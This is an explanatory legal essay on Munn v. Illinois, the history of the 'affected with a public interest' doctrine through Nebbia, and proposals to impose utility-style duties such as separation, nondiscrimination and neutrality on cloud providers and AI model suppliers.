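# Munn v. Illinois, "Affected with a Public Interest" and Utility Duties for AI

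## What did Munn v. Illinois decide about the Chicago grain elevators?

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Illinois to cap what Chicago's grain elevators charged for storing grain. The elevators were privately built and owned, but the Court upheld the cap because their business was "affected with a public interest", a phrase from seventeenth-century English law for private property that the public may regulate because of how its owner uses it. The case matters to debates about AI because some legal scholars think that companies selling computing power or access to AI models now have roughly the same position the elevators had, between many businesses and their market.

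These scholars usually describe the supply of AI as a "stack" of four layers. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them as chips, cloud computing (data-centre capacity for rent), models, and the applications people use. The most relevant models here are foundation models, large models trained on broad data that other companies use to build many different applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. The comparison with the elevators mostly concerns cloud computing and models. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) calls the three largest cloud companies gatekeepers, and Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026) uses the same word for the companies that supply models.

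### The elevators and the 1871 statute

By the 1870s seven or eight western states were sending their grain to Chicago by rail and water. Most of it then went by ship across the Great Lakes towards the Atlantic. In between, it passed through an elevator, a huge warehouse with the river harbour on one side and railway tracks on the other. Steam-driven machinery lifted the grain from boats or railway cars into tall bins and later loaded it for shipment east. A single elevator held between 300,000 and 1,000,000 bushels. Shippers could not easily bypass the elevators because, according to the history magazine American Heritage, the rail connections made direct shipment to eastern cities difficult or impossible.

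The elevators handled too much grain to keep each farmer's separate. Inspectors graded the grain, the elevator mixed grain from different owners, and each owner got a receipt for a stated number of bushels, redeemable in grain of the same kind. Merchants traded these receipts, which American Heritage likens to bank bills. Owners therefore depended on the warehouse to deal honestly as well as to charge a fair price.

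Chicago had fourteen of these warehouses in 1874. They had about thirty owners, but nine firms controlled them all. Each year the firms agreed on common rates instead of competing on price, and they published the rates in the newspapers in January. The Court took its description of the trade from a brief for the elevator's side, so the description was not hostile to the firms.

Illinois adopted a constitution in 1870 that declared all elevators "public warehouses" and directed the legislature to protect the people who grew and shipped grain. In April 1871 the legislature passed a statute that capped charges at elevators storing grain in bulk in cities of at least 100,000 people. The maximum was two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each further fifteen days. The proprietor needed a licence from the county's circuit court, which could revoke it, and had to post a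 $10,000 bond. He also had to publish his rates each January, charge them without discrimination, and not raise them during the year.

Under the cap, according to Justice Stephen Field's dissent, the firms could charge no more for the first thirty days of storage than they had charged for the first twenty, and no more for each additional fifteen days than they had charged for each additional ten. On those figures, the price of storing a bushel for sixty days fell from four cents to three.

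Ira Munn and George Scott ran the North-western Elevator, which they had built in 1862 on leased ground. They did not take out a licence or post a bond, and they kept charging the rates published in January 1872, which were above the cap. Their lawyers argued that accepting a licence would have waived the right to challenge the law. The state prosecuted them in June 1872, and the Criminal Court of Cook County fined them $100. The Illinois Supreme Court affirmed the conviction 3–2, and the partners took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

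Munn and Scott's main argument there rested on the Fourteenth Amendment, which says no state may "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". They reasoned that if a state could tell an owner what to charge, it had taken part of his property. Courts would later use the due process clause to strike down price regulation, as Munn and Scott wanted in the 1870s.

### Waite's argument

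The Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two on March 1, 1877, according to an Oxford University Press case summary. Chief Justice Morrison Waite delivered the opinion but may not have written it. In 1938, the Stanford law professor Charles Fairman believed he had found a manuscript proving that Justice Joseph Bradley ghostwrote the opinion (Macey and Richardson, *The Public Law of Public Utilities*, 2025).

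Waite began with the police power, a state's general power to legislate for public health, safety and welfare. It rested on an old maxim that each person must use his own property so as not to injure others. Waite argued that governments had long used this power to set prices as well as to prevent harm. English and American legislatures had fixed maximum charges for ferries, carriers, cabmen, bakers, millers, wharf-owners and innkeepers. In 1820, Congress had let the city of Washington regulate the rates at private wharves and the fees for sweeping chimneys. Nobody had successfully argued that such laws took property without due process. The Fourteenth Amendment repeated a guarantee from older constitutions, so in Waite's view it could not have suddenly made all price regulation unlawful. Some price laws might still deprive owners of their property, and he needed a way to identify those laws.

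Waite found the principle in *De Portibus Maris*, a treatise on ports by Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century Lord Chief Justice of England. Hale wrote that a man may ordinarily set up a wharf or a crane and charge whatever his customers will agree to. But if everyone who comes to the port must use that public wharf, either because the crown has licensed no other or "because there is no other wharf in that port", the charges must be "reasonable and moderate". The wharf and crane are then "affected with a public interest" and are no longer *juris privati* only, meaning a matter of private right alone. Waite also cited an English case of 1810 about the London Dock Company, which alone could store certain imported wines before the importer paid duty on them. The judges held the company to reasonable charges, and Lord Ellenborough thought a "virtual monopoly" was enough for Hale's principle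 to apply.

Waite drew a rule from these sources but worded it much more broadly. Property takes on a public interest, he wrote, when its owner uses it so as "to make it of public consequence, and affect the community at large". An owner who does this in effect grants the public an interest in the use, and must accept public control until he stops using the property that way. Much of the trouble with *Munn* arises because Hale was writing about a wharf that traders could not avoid, while Waite's sentence, taken by itself, doesn't require a monopoly.

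Waite concluded that the Chicago elevators might be a "virtual" monopoly, because nine firms owned them and agreed on prices, and a vast amount of grain had to pass through them. Borrowing a phrase from the owners' own lawyers, he wrote that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce", where they "take toll from all who pass". He found it hard to see why the owners did not exercise "a sort of public office" if ferrymen and innkeepers did. He also insisted that the facts of the trade gave it this public character, regardless of how the Illinois constitution labelled it.

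Yet Waite asked for little proof of those facts. If circumstances *could* exist that would justify the statute, the Court had to presume they did when the legislature passed it. Applying a factual test this deferentially left most of the judgment to Illinois.

Waite held that an old principle could apply to a new kind of commerce, so it did not matter that the elevator trade was only about twenty years old. Nor did it matter that Munn and Scott had built before the statute, because they had done so subject to the state's existing power to regulate. A harder objection was that even a regulated owner has a right to reasonable compensation, and that judges should decide what is reasonable. Waite replied that legislatures had customarily set the maximum themselves. The common law (the law that judges make through their decisions) also already limited such businesses to a reasonable charge, which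 was itself a form of price regulation. No one owns a rule of the common law, so a legislature could replace "reasonable" with a number. He conceded that legislatures might abuse the power, but wrote that for protection against such abuse "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts."

Chief Justice Waite answered the remaining objections briefly. The elevators operated wholly inside Illinois, so the state could regulate them at least until Congress acted on their part in interstate trade. The constitutional ban on favouring one state's ports applied only to Congress.

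### Field's dissent

Field, with Justice William Strong concurring, called the majority's principle "subversive of the rights of private property". His main objection was that it had no limit. He argued that the public has a far greater interest in housing than in grain storage, so Waite's reasoning would let a legislature set the rent of every home, as well as the prices of cloth, machinery, books and household utensils. Field could find "hardly an enterprise or business" of any size that did not affect the community in Waite's sense, and he foresaw legislatures setting prices for everything "from a calico gown to a city mansion". He also argued that Illinois could not make the elevators public by declaring them so, just as a tailor's shop would stay private even if the state named it a public workshop.

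Field based this on his view that property's value comes from using it and keeping what it earns. An owner who keeps the title but must accept less than his costs has, for all practical purposes, lost the property. Field accepted the police power, but as a way to prevent danger rather than control prices. A city could dictate the thickness of walls, require exits in a theatre or forbid the storage of gunpowder, but the dangers in those cases had nothing to do with the owner's prices.

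Field would have allowed a price cap where the government had given the owner a special privilege, such as a ferry franchise or a cabman's reserved place on a public street, because the cap was then a condition of the privilege. He read Hale and the London Dock case the same way, as being about licensed or dedicated wharves and a monopoly created by Parliament. Illinois had given Munn and Scott no such privilege, so in his view it could not cap their prices.

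Hale does not clearly support either judge. He writes of a "public wharf", which favors Field's reading, but he also covers the only wharf in a new port, which has a monopoly by circumstance rather than by royal grant. Chicago looks more like the second case, if nine firms that agreed on prices each year can be treated as a single wharf.

Field's complaint about limits seems right as a criticism of Waite's general sentence, because Waite never says what would keep the rule from reaching landlords or tailors. It is much less persuasive as a criticism of the result. The elevator owners, unlike landlords and tailors, controlled a point on the main trade route of seven or eight states and published a joint price list each January. An opinion that relied only on this virtual monopoly would have avoided most of Field's criticism. Instead, in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Court eventually stopped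 treating "affected with a public interest" as a limit on which businesses a legislature may regulate.

### A permission to legislate

Munn and Scott asked the U.S. Supreme Court to strike down the price cap, the licence and the ban on discriminatory charges that Illinois had enacted, and it refused. Waite described the question as one of "power, not of expediency", so the Court ruled only that the legislature could enact these rules and did not decide whether the cap was a good idea. The justices did not fix a price themselves or order any elevator to accept anyone's grain. Waite also remarked that where a business affects the public interest and no statute covers it, courts must decide what charge is reasonable, but this remark did not affect the outcome because Illinois had a statute.

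The duty of common carriers is older and works differently. A common carrier is a business, such as a railroad, that must serve all comers on reasonable and equal terms. Judges developed this duty, along with a similar one for innkeepers. Ramzanali and Rajan write that the innkeepers' duty existed in England by the fourteenth century. Ray (2024) explains in *Off the Rails* that a customer wrongly turned away by a carrier could sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, without waiting for a legislature to act.

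Ray thinks *Munn* muddled this body of law. On Ray's account, two kinds of business owed such duties before the Fourteenth Amendment: those that offered to carry goods or people, or to lodge travellers, for the public at large, and those that had accepted a government franchise, such as a legal monopoly or the power to take land. Ray argues that the phrase "affected with a public interest" belonged to the second group, much as Field had said, and that Waite stretched it to cover any property in whose use the public has an interest. This is a fair worry if courts take *Munn* as a definition of who is a common carrier, but the holding is narrower. Waite compared the elevators to carriers to show that a state could regulate them, and he did not hold that they had to serve every customer if no statute required it.

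"Public utility" is a looser term than either. It normally means a provider of an essential service, privately or publicly owned, with special duties on access, price and quality. Felix Frankfurter, who taught the subject at Harvard before becoming a justice, had in mind services such as "light, heat, power, water, transportation, and communication" (quoted in The Regulatory Review). Cohen (2026) points out in *Public Utility for What?* that people use the term for a type of resource, a type of regulation, or an arrangement in which government steers private companies into supplying infrastructure. So someone who calls a cloud company a public utility may be describing the company or proposing a law for it, and the label alone doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

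If a supplier cuts off a software firm's access to the AI model on which the firm built its product, *Munn* gives the firm no claim against the supplier. *Munn* would help a state defend a statute forbidding the cut-off, if the state had passed one. Without a statute, the firm would have to persuade a court that the supplier was a common carrier. Such a ruling would have consequences well beyond one dispute. Ray notes that if courts treated social media platforms as common carriers, people across the country could sue them for any failure to serve on equal terms.

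## What is left of the "affected with a public interest" test after Nebbia v. New York?

The test no longer limits which businesses a legislature may regulate. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court stopped requiring states to show that a business was "affected with a public interest" before they controlled its prices. The phrase survives in statutes and in a continuing argument about common carriers. After *Munn*, the Court had first loosened the test and then tightened it, and *Nebbia* makes sense only in light of both changes.

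### From Chicago to every elevator in North Dakota

The loosening began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Budd v. New York* (1892). New York had capped the charge for lifting, weighing and discharging grain at five-eighths of a cent a bushel in cities of at least 130,000 people. J. Talman Budd, the manager of a Buffalo elevator, charged one cent a bushel on 51,000 bushels, and the trial court fined him $250. In companion cases from Brooklyn, the elevator operators' lawyers argued that nobody in the port of New York could fix a common rate as the Chicago firms had, because the port would always have real competition. The Court reaffirmed *Munn* and upheld the law.

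Two years later, in *Brass v. North Dakota* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a limit on grain elevator charges where competition was even more evident. An 1891 North Dakota law declared every elevator that handled grain for profit a public warehouse, and set a maximum of two cents a bushel for receiving grain and storing it for twenty days. Norman Brass ran a $3,000 elevator at Grand Harbor, a railway stop with fewer than a hundred residents. A local farmer, Louis Stoeser, brought him 58 bushels and offered two cents a bushel, but Brass wanted two and a half. Brass told the court, without contradiction, that the state had about 600 elevators and grain warehouses under more than 125 competing owners, and that anyone could cheaply buy land to build another. The Supreme Court nevertheless found no substantial difference from *Munn* and *Budd*.

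*Brass* involved a duty to serve as well as a price cap, because the trial court ordered Brass to accept Stoeser's grain at the legal rate for as long as he had room. Brass objected that he was mainly a grain trader, that he needed the bins to fill his own contracts, and that storing other people's wheat was a sideline. The Supreme Court read the statute as exempting only elevators built solely for the owner's grain, so the exemption didn't cover Brass, who also stored grain for others. A cloud company that trains its own AI models on the same machines it rents out could raise much the same objection as Brass.

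### The test becomes a barrier

In the 1920s the Court turned the phrase from a reason for upholding laws into a condition that laws had to meet. Kansas had declared transport, utilities and the production of food, clothing and fuel to be affected with a public interest. It gave a three-judge "industrial court" power to fix wages when a labour dispute endangered public peace or health. The industrial court ordered the Charles Wolff Packing Company, a small meatpacker with 300 employees, to raise its wage bill by more than $400 a week, although the firm had lost $100,000 the year before.

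The company won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chas. Wolff Packing Co. v. Court of Ind. Relations* (1923). Chief Justice William Howard Taft sorted public businesses into three classes:

- businesses that operate under a government grant and owe the public service in return, such as railroads and utilities;
- a few trades that the law had treated as exceptional since early times, such as inns, cabs and grist mills;
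- businesses that began as private but had since come to hold a "peculiar relation to the public", for which Taft cited *Munn*.

Only the last class could grow, and Taft held that a legislature's declaration was not enough to put a business in it, so judges had to examine the facts. He never decided whether meatpacking belonged in that class. He held that even if it did, Kansas could not force an employer and its workers to keep a business running on the state's terms, because neither had taken on a duty of continuous service by entering the trade.

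The U.S. Supreme Court next struck down New York's limit on theatre ticket resale prices, in *Tyson v. Banton* (1927). The 1922 statute barred anyone from reselling a ticket for more than fifty cents above its printed price, and a broker that sold about 300,000 tickets a year had challenged it. Justice George Sutherland wrote that a business isn't affected with a public interest merely because it is large or because people care whether it survives. Its owner must have devoted it to public use, in effect granting the public an interest in that use, and a theatre had no duty to admit everyone who applied. Sutherland admitted that Waite's general sentence in *Munn*, read literally, would cover every large industry and some small ones, so he confined it to the facts of the elevator trade. Post, in *The Taft Court Social and Economic Legislation*, describes this bar on price-fixing outside "affected"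 businesses as new doctrine that the Taft Court created. Over the next two years the Court used it to strike down a cap on employment agencies' fees and control of gasoline prices.

The Oklahoma law in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) regulated entry into the ice business rather than prices. It required anyone who made or sold ice to hold a licence, which a state commission could refuse if existing plants already met local needs. A licensed company sued Liebmann for trying to do business in Oklahoma City without one. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann. Sutherland, again writing for the Court, thought ice-making was as private a business as that of "the grocer, the dairyman, the butcher".

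Yet he accepted that Oklahoma could license cotton gins. Macey and Richardson find it hard to see what separated gins from ice plants, but Sutherland gave a fairly concrete reason. A cotton grower usually could not afford his own gin and had to use the one nearby, whose operator could then overcharge him, whereas a household with gas or electricity could buy an appliance that made ice. The ice licence also kept out newcomers, and so tended to create a monopoly rather than restrain one. Of all the attempts to give the phrase a meaning, Sutherland's distinction comes closest to a usable chokepoint test, because it depends on whether customers can avoid the supplier.

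### Nebbia and the nine-cent quart

By 1932 New York's dairy farmers were selling milk for much less than it cost them to produce. In January 1933 they received little more than half their costs. A legislative committee held thirteen public hearings, heard 254 witnesses and wrote a 473-page report. The committee explained that milk spoils quickly and demand changes daily, so the industry has to carry a surplus of about 20 percent. Large distributors bore much of this surplus, so smaller ones that did not could undercut them. The larger firms then cut their own prices, at the farmers' expense as well as their own.

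The legislature responded by creating a Milk Control Board that could set minimum and maximum prices. On April 17, 1933, the Board ordered stores to charge at least nine cents a quart and distributors who sold directly to consumers to charge ten. Two days later, a Rochester grocer named Nebbia sold two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents. The milk alone should have cost that much, so the bread was free, and the statute expressly forbade discounts disguised as combined prices. A court convicted Nebbia and fined him.

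A corner grocer did not have the power over his customers that Munn and Scott had over shippers. The New York law also set a minimum price, whereas the Illinois law had set a maximum, so it protected farmers and made shoppers pay more. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four.

Justice Owen Roberts, writing for the majority, conceded that dairying was not a public utility, that nobody had suggested a monopoly, and that nobody in the trade depended on a government franchise. Nebbia's lawyers thought these facts should decide the case, but Roberts replied that the due process clause doesn't mention prices and protects them no more than the other terms on which a business operates. It requires only that a law not be arbitrary and that its methods have a "real and substantial relation" to its purpose. Given what the committee had found about price-cutting, a minimum price met that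 standard.

Roberts then reinterpreted *Munn*, arguing that the Chicago elevators were not really a monopoly. They were well placed, and much of the public found it very inconvenient to go elsewhere. *Brass* supported this reading, since North Dakota had controlled the rates of hundreds of competing elevators. He concluded that the businesses "affected with a public interest" formed "no closed class or category", and that the phrase meant only that a legislature had an adequate reason to control an industry for the public good. Decisions such as *Tyson* could now stand only if the laws they struck down had been arbitrary.

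Roberts's account of *Munn* is doubtful. Macey and Richardson point out that Waite nowhere equated the phrase with the police power, as Roberts did. New York hadn't asked the Court to go that far. Its lawyers had argued more cautiously that milk resembled a utility, and had offered an article suggesting that milk distribution tended towards natural monopoly (a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several). In dissent, Justice James McReynolds objected that Waite's long comparison with ferries and mills would have been pointless if public concern were enough. He was probably right about what Waite meant. But *Brass* had been law for forty years by then, and it is hard to reconcile with any reading of *Munn* that requires a monopoly.

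McReynolds wrote for himself and Justices Willis Van Devanter, Sutherland and Pierce Butler. He thought that fixing one seller's price to help another was "management, control, dictation" rather than regulation, and that a legislature that could do this for milk could do it for shoes, clothing or labour. He also doubted that the scheme would work, because the order raised prices in shops without fixing what farmers received, and shoppers already had too little money to buy the surplus. He wrote that there was "a superabundance" of milk, but that "no child can purchase" it below the official price.

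The statute partly addressed McReynolds's objection, because it also let the Board set the prices paid to farmers and revoke the licence of a dealer who kept a price increase instead of passing it on. Even so, his economic objection to the order that Nebbia broke was serious. The majority replied that courts have no business judging whether an economic policy is wise.

After *Nebbia*, therefore, the Constitution no longer requires a state to prove in court that a company controls a chokepoint before regulating its prices. Market power may still be the best policy reason for regulating them.

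In *Olsen v. Nebraska* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that *Nebbia* had "discarded" the "affected with a public interest" test. Nebraska had limited private employment agencies' fees to ten percent of a worker's first month's pay. Agencies that placed clerical and professional workers argued that competition, including from free public agencies, already kept fees down. Justice William Douglas answered that the state did not have to show that abuses persisted despite competition. The Court also overruled its 1928 decision protecting such agencies.

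After *Nebbia*, legislatures kept using the phrase "affected with a public interest" to state why they were regulating. Congress put it in the Natural Gas Act of 1938, and Texas applied it to social media platforms in 2021. A statute requiring cloud companies to treat customers equally could also use it, but the phrase would do little to help defend the statute against a due process challenge.

### The limits that remain

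A legislature with the power to control prices may not set them at any level it likes. In an 1890 railway case from Minnesota, the Supreme Court held that judges must be able to review whether a rate is reasonable. Justice Bradley protested that this practically overruled *Munn*, which had told owners to seek their remedy at the polls. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Court struck down Nebraska's railway rates and held that a regulated company must be able to earn a fair return on the fair value of its property.

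The Court replaced this formula in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). The commission had set 6.5 percent as a fair return for a gas company. An appeals court rejected the order because the commission had not based the return on the present value of the company's property. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts should judge a rate order by its result rather than its method of calculation. The protection still has some force. Macey and Richardson describe a 1987 case in which a federal appeals court required a new hearing for an electric utility that had paid no dividends for four years and could not raise long-term capital.

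This rule matters most for price caps. A company subject only to a nondiscrimination rule must treat similar customers alike but can still set the price they pay, so it would struggle to show that the rule had confiscated its property. Macey and Richardson also argue that only the kinds of business that courts treated as utilities before *Nebbia* can bring this constitutional claim. If they are right, a cloud company fighting a price cap might have to argue that it is a utility.

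State borders place a separate limit on price regulation. Waite had let Illinois regulate the elevators, at least until Congress acted, even though the grain was on its way to other states. In *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway v. Illinois* (1886), the Court narrowed *Munn* on this point only, and held that a state could not regulate railway charges for journeys into other states. States could still control elevator rates, and Brass, who sold all his wheat in Minnesota, lost when he raised the interstate argument in 1894. Soon after *Nebbia*, the Court applied the same limit to New York's milk controls, and held that the state could not stop a dealer from selling milk bought more cheaply outside it.

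AI services routinely cross state lines. A customer in Illinois, for example, may be using a model that runs in a Virginia data centre. The modern Court is more tolerant of state laws that have effects elsewhere than *Wabash* might suggest. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) it allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A state AI law would still be safer if it covered only sales to customers in the state and treated local and outside suppliers alike. Congress doesn't have this difficulty, because the Constitution gives it power over interstate commerce. By 1941 the Court had upheld federal minimum prices for milk on that basis.

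The First Amendment is the least settled of these limits. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited the ability of large social media platforms to remove users or their posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither appeals court had properly analysed whether the laws were invalid on their face, rather than in particular applications. But the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a business that compiles and curates other people's speech from having to include messages it would rather leave out.

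A duty to rent out processors at a uniform price is unlikely to raise that problem. A rule that stopped a developer from making its model refuse certain requests would be much more likely to raise it, and the rule's validity might depend on whether a model's output is the developer's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech. That ruling left the question open and does not bind other courts.

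### Who counts as a common carrier?

*Nebbia* lets a legislature regulate a business whether or not it is a common carrier. Common-carrier status still matters because courts can enforce a carrier's duty to serve without a statute, and because a carrier may have weaker speech rights than other companies. Ray describes three ways courts could rule on those speech rights. They could hold that the First Amendment binds common carriers as it binds the government, that the duty to serve all speakers overrides a carrier's own speech rights, or that carriers have the same protection as other businesses open to the public. Florida and Texas both relied on common-carrier law to justify their platform statutes.

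Justice Clarence Thomas had encouraged this approach in a 2021 opinion in a case about President Trump blocking users on Twitter. Thomas suggested that some digital platforms might be similar enough to common carriers for legislatures to regulate them that way. He noted that courts had justified common carriers' special duties on different grounds, including a company's market power and its offer to serve the public. He thought the "public interest" ground was "hardly helpful" because it could describe almost anything.

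Appeals judges then disagreed about the platforms. In the Texas case, Judge Andrew Oldham relied heavily on *Munn* and the decisions that followed it to call the platforms common carriers, in a part of his opinion that his colleagues did not join. In the Florida case, Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that the platforms were not common carriers and that a state could not force them to be. The Supreme Court's majority in *Moody* did not mention the question, although Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering it.

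Ray would drop both market power and public interest from the test and keep only the two older "tracks," public carriage and government franchises. The Supreme Court held in 1894 that a telegraph company does not hold a message as a carrier holds a parcel, so on Ray's theory telegraphs qualified only under the franchise track, because they used public rights-of-way. Ray puts cable companies and internet providers in the same track and finds that social media platforms fit neither.

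An AI developer would probably fit neither track as well, since it carries no goods or passengers and needs no special access to public land to offer a model. A cloud provider that built its data centres with public money might fit slightly better, because Ray counts public funding as a possible franchise.

Macey and Richardson's history suggests that the law was never as tidy as Ray's tracks, though they don't propose a rival definition of a common carrier. States tried to regulate taxis, cotton gins and milk as utilities, while judges argued for decades over which businesses were public. Some of Ray's own evidence also supports this view. In the 1880s, courts in Nebraska and Indiana relied on *Munn* to treat telephone companies as common carriers, which Ray regards as part of the confusion that *Munn* caused. Ray also defines common carriers by how lawyers would have understood them in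 1791 and 1868, when the states ratified the Bill of Rights and the Fourteenth Amendment. Both dates precede *Munn*, so the definition excludes it.

Ray's theory is most persuasive where there is no statute, because the older categories restrain judges who could otherwise impose a duty to serve on any important business. Ray also argues that even Congress cannot make a company operate as a common carrier if it is not one already, especially where this would reduce its constitutional rights. That concern is reasonable for speech, but it is a much weaker objection to ordinary rules on price and access, because under *Nebbia* a legislature can require a company to serve all customers on equal terms without calling it a common carrier.

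## Which utility duties have been proposed for cloud providers and AI models?

The proposals draw on four old kinds of regulation. A legislature could bar a company from its customers' lines of business, require it to treat customers equally, set its prices, or require its service to work with its rivals' services. Two papers from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, put several of these rules into draft federal statutes, one for cloud providers and one for companies that sell access to foundation models.

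Since *Nebbia*, proposals for utility duties have needed a policy reason for singling out a business rather than a constitutional one. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) looks for that reason in what American utilities had in common. His examples include railroads, banks, wharves, slaughterhouses, grain elevators and blacksmiths. He thinks the test was always family resemblance rather than a fixed list of criteria.

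Most of these businesses sold something that other people needed for their own work. They usually sold services rather than goods, which gave them more power because customers cannot trade a service among themselves. Competition was also weak, sometimes because one firm or a few could serve the whole market most efficiently, and sometimes because the service gained value as more people joined it. Sitaraman also counts "functional monopolies", which include firms whose customers would find it expensive to leave.

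That last category is very wide. It includes payroll software, which other businesses need and dislike replacing, but which few people would regulate like a railroad. A legislature can use a family resemblance to identify businesses to consider, but the resemblance doesn't limit which ones it may regulate, so Field's complaint about Waite's opinion applies here too.

The proposals don't depend on *Munn*. Narechania and Sitaraman rely on the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law). When they set out their tools, they cite statutes and a textbook that Sitaraman co-wrote, but not *Munn* or *Nebbia*. Ramzanali and Rajan cite neither case either. The omission matters little because they all argue about how a legislature should regulate, not whether it may. The law professor Kevin Werbach, however, applied the older phrase "affected with a public interest" to cloud computing in *The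 Network Utility* (2011).

### How the four tools would work

Structural separation bans a company from owning certain businesses that compete with its customers. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from carrying goods for companies in which they held a stake. A railroad that owned a coal mine therefore no longer had an incentive to give its own coal the best service. In AI, the two scholars would bar cloud providers from owning models or applications, so that they could not favour their own over their customers'. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would sell computing power much as an electricity company sells current. Regulators could still let them design chips if that improved the service.

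A nondiscrimination rule lets the company keep both businesses but requires it to treat its own business and everyone else's alike. It must accept all customers, with limited exceptions, and charge similar customers the same price. Without the pricing requirement, a company could accept a rival as a customer but charge it more than it could afford. Regulators traditionally made firms file their prices in a public schedule, called a tariff, and charge only those prices. Illinois required much the same of Chicago's grain elevators in 1871. Narechania and Sitaraman think this rule could apply to chip companies while chips are scarce, cloud providers, large commercial stores of training data, and foundation models and their APIs (the paid interfaces through which outside software sends requests to a model).

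Under rate regulation, a public agency sets a utility's prices. The aim is to stop the utility from restricting supply to raise prices, while leaving it a reasonable return. Rate regulation is the tool closest to the price cap in *Munn*, but it has the smallest role in the AI proposals. Narechania and Sitaraman describe it as an occasional addition to a nondiscrimination rule, and they don't name a layer of AI where an agency should set prices.

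Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave and for new firms to enter. Telephone companies had to connect their networks, so that a small company's customers could call everyone else's, and had to let people keep their numbers when they switched. Similar rules could require cloud providers to make it easier for customers to move work between them. With a common API, an application built on an OpenAI model could send its requests to a Google model instead. The most ambitious version would require competing developers to use federated learning, which trains a shared model while each participant's data stay on its own machines. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that this raises problems with personal data. Federated learning would also make rivals share improvements to their main product, a much more demanding duty than connecting telephone calls.

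The two scholars prefer separation to nondiscrimination as a way to prevent a company from favouring its own products, because separation is easier to enforce. A regulator only has to find out whether the company owns the forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, it must compare prices and service across many customers, or wait for complaints from firms that may be afraid to accuse a supplier they depend on. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation that found that a large cloud provider gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve its partner, a model developer. The start-up could easily have mistaken this for an ordinary shortage.

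After separation, a cloud company could still turn away or overcharge some customers. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore recommend both rules where a company is dominant or other businesses build on its service.

### A bill to break up and regulate the cloud

Asad Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* includes a complete sample bill. The bill covers companies that rent out computing hardware or the platforms on which customers run their own software. It sets no minimum company size, because Ramzanali thinks small businesses play no meaningful part in this market. It does not cover companies that build data centres only for themselves, as Meta has done.

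The bill would ban a cloud provider from owning a business that offers AI models, AI applications or finished online software, starting twelve months after enactment. It treats a parent company as a provider, so Amazon could not keep both its cloud arm, AWS, and its voice assistant, Alexa. It would also ban any stake that gives the provider sensitive information or influence over strategy, which might include Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic. Ramzanali argues that a break-up need not hurt shareholders, because they would exchange one asset for another and the separate companies might be worth more.

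Separation looks less simple under the bill than under the Hepburn Act. A coal mine is easy to tell from a railroad, but AWS alone lists 356 products. The bill therefore directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to describe the main categories of cloud product. It also bars a provider from owning a line of business that merely "utilizes" an AI model, except to improve its own cloud operations. Read literally, that could cover almost any part of a modern company. Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* lists separation last, for use if necessary, and the bill's other parts could work without it.

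Those other parts include a neutrality rule, under which a provider could not discriminate among similarly situated users in access, price or quality, and would have to publish its prices and its policies on denying service. It could not give its affiliates priority when capacity runs short. Volume discounts and free credits would also be illegal, because Ramzanali thinks they produce private, customised prices. That ban would raise costs for young companies that now run on free credits.

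The bill would let customers take their data to another provider without paying a fee. This provision is the bill's closest parallel to *Munn*, because it caps one price at zero. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and an injured customer could sue for three times its losses.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator went further in its March 2026 white paper, *After the AI Crash*. According to the Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, the paper suggests reforms for Congress to consider if AI investment collapses, including turning stranded data centres into a public cloud and passing a "Glass-Steagall for AI", a reference to the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from the securities business.

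### AI Neutrality and the Windsurf case

For foundation models, Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule without a break-up. They compare it to net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies may not block or slow lawful internet traffic. They adapted their proposal's main clause from the Communications Act of 1934, which followed the railroad law of 1887.

Under their model statute, a provider may not unjustly or unreasonably discriminate among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, usage limits, reliability or the model versions available to them. It may not give undue preference to businesses it owns, companies it has invested in, its investors or its partners. It may not charge customers for switching models or use their confidential business information to compete with them. It must publish its prices and its policies on service quality and refusals. It may still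 sell different tiers of service at different prices, provided the tiers don't become a way to discriminate unreasonably.

The statute covers far more companies than the gatekeepers that Ramzanali and Rajan worry about. It has no threshold for size or market power, so a start-up selling its first model would have the same duties as OpenAI. Its definition of a foundation model doesn't require broad training data or many uses, so a commercial spam filter might qualify.

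Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent wrote and reviewed software. Users could choose among models, and the default was a version of Anthropic's Claude. In April 2025, when Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, OpenAI began talks to buy it for $3 billion. Reports of a deal appeared in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the company's API access to Claude models. Some frustrated users left for competitors.

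A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said more directly at a conference that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding agent, Claude Code, so it had another reason to want Windsurf weaker.

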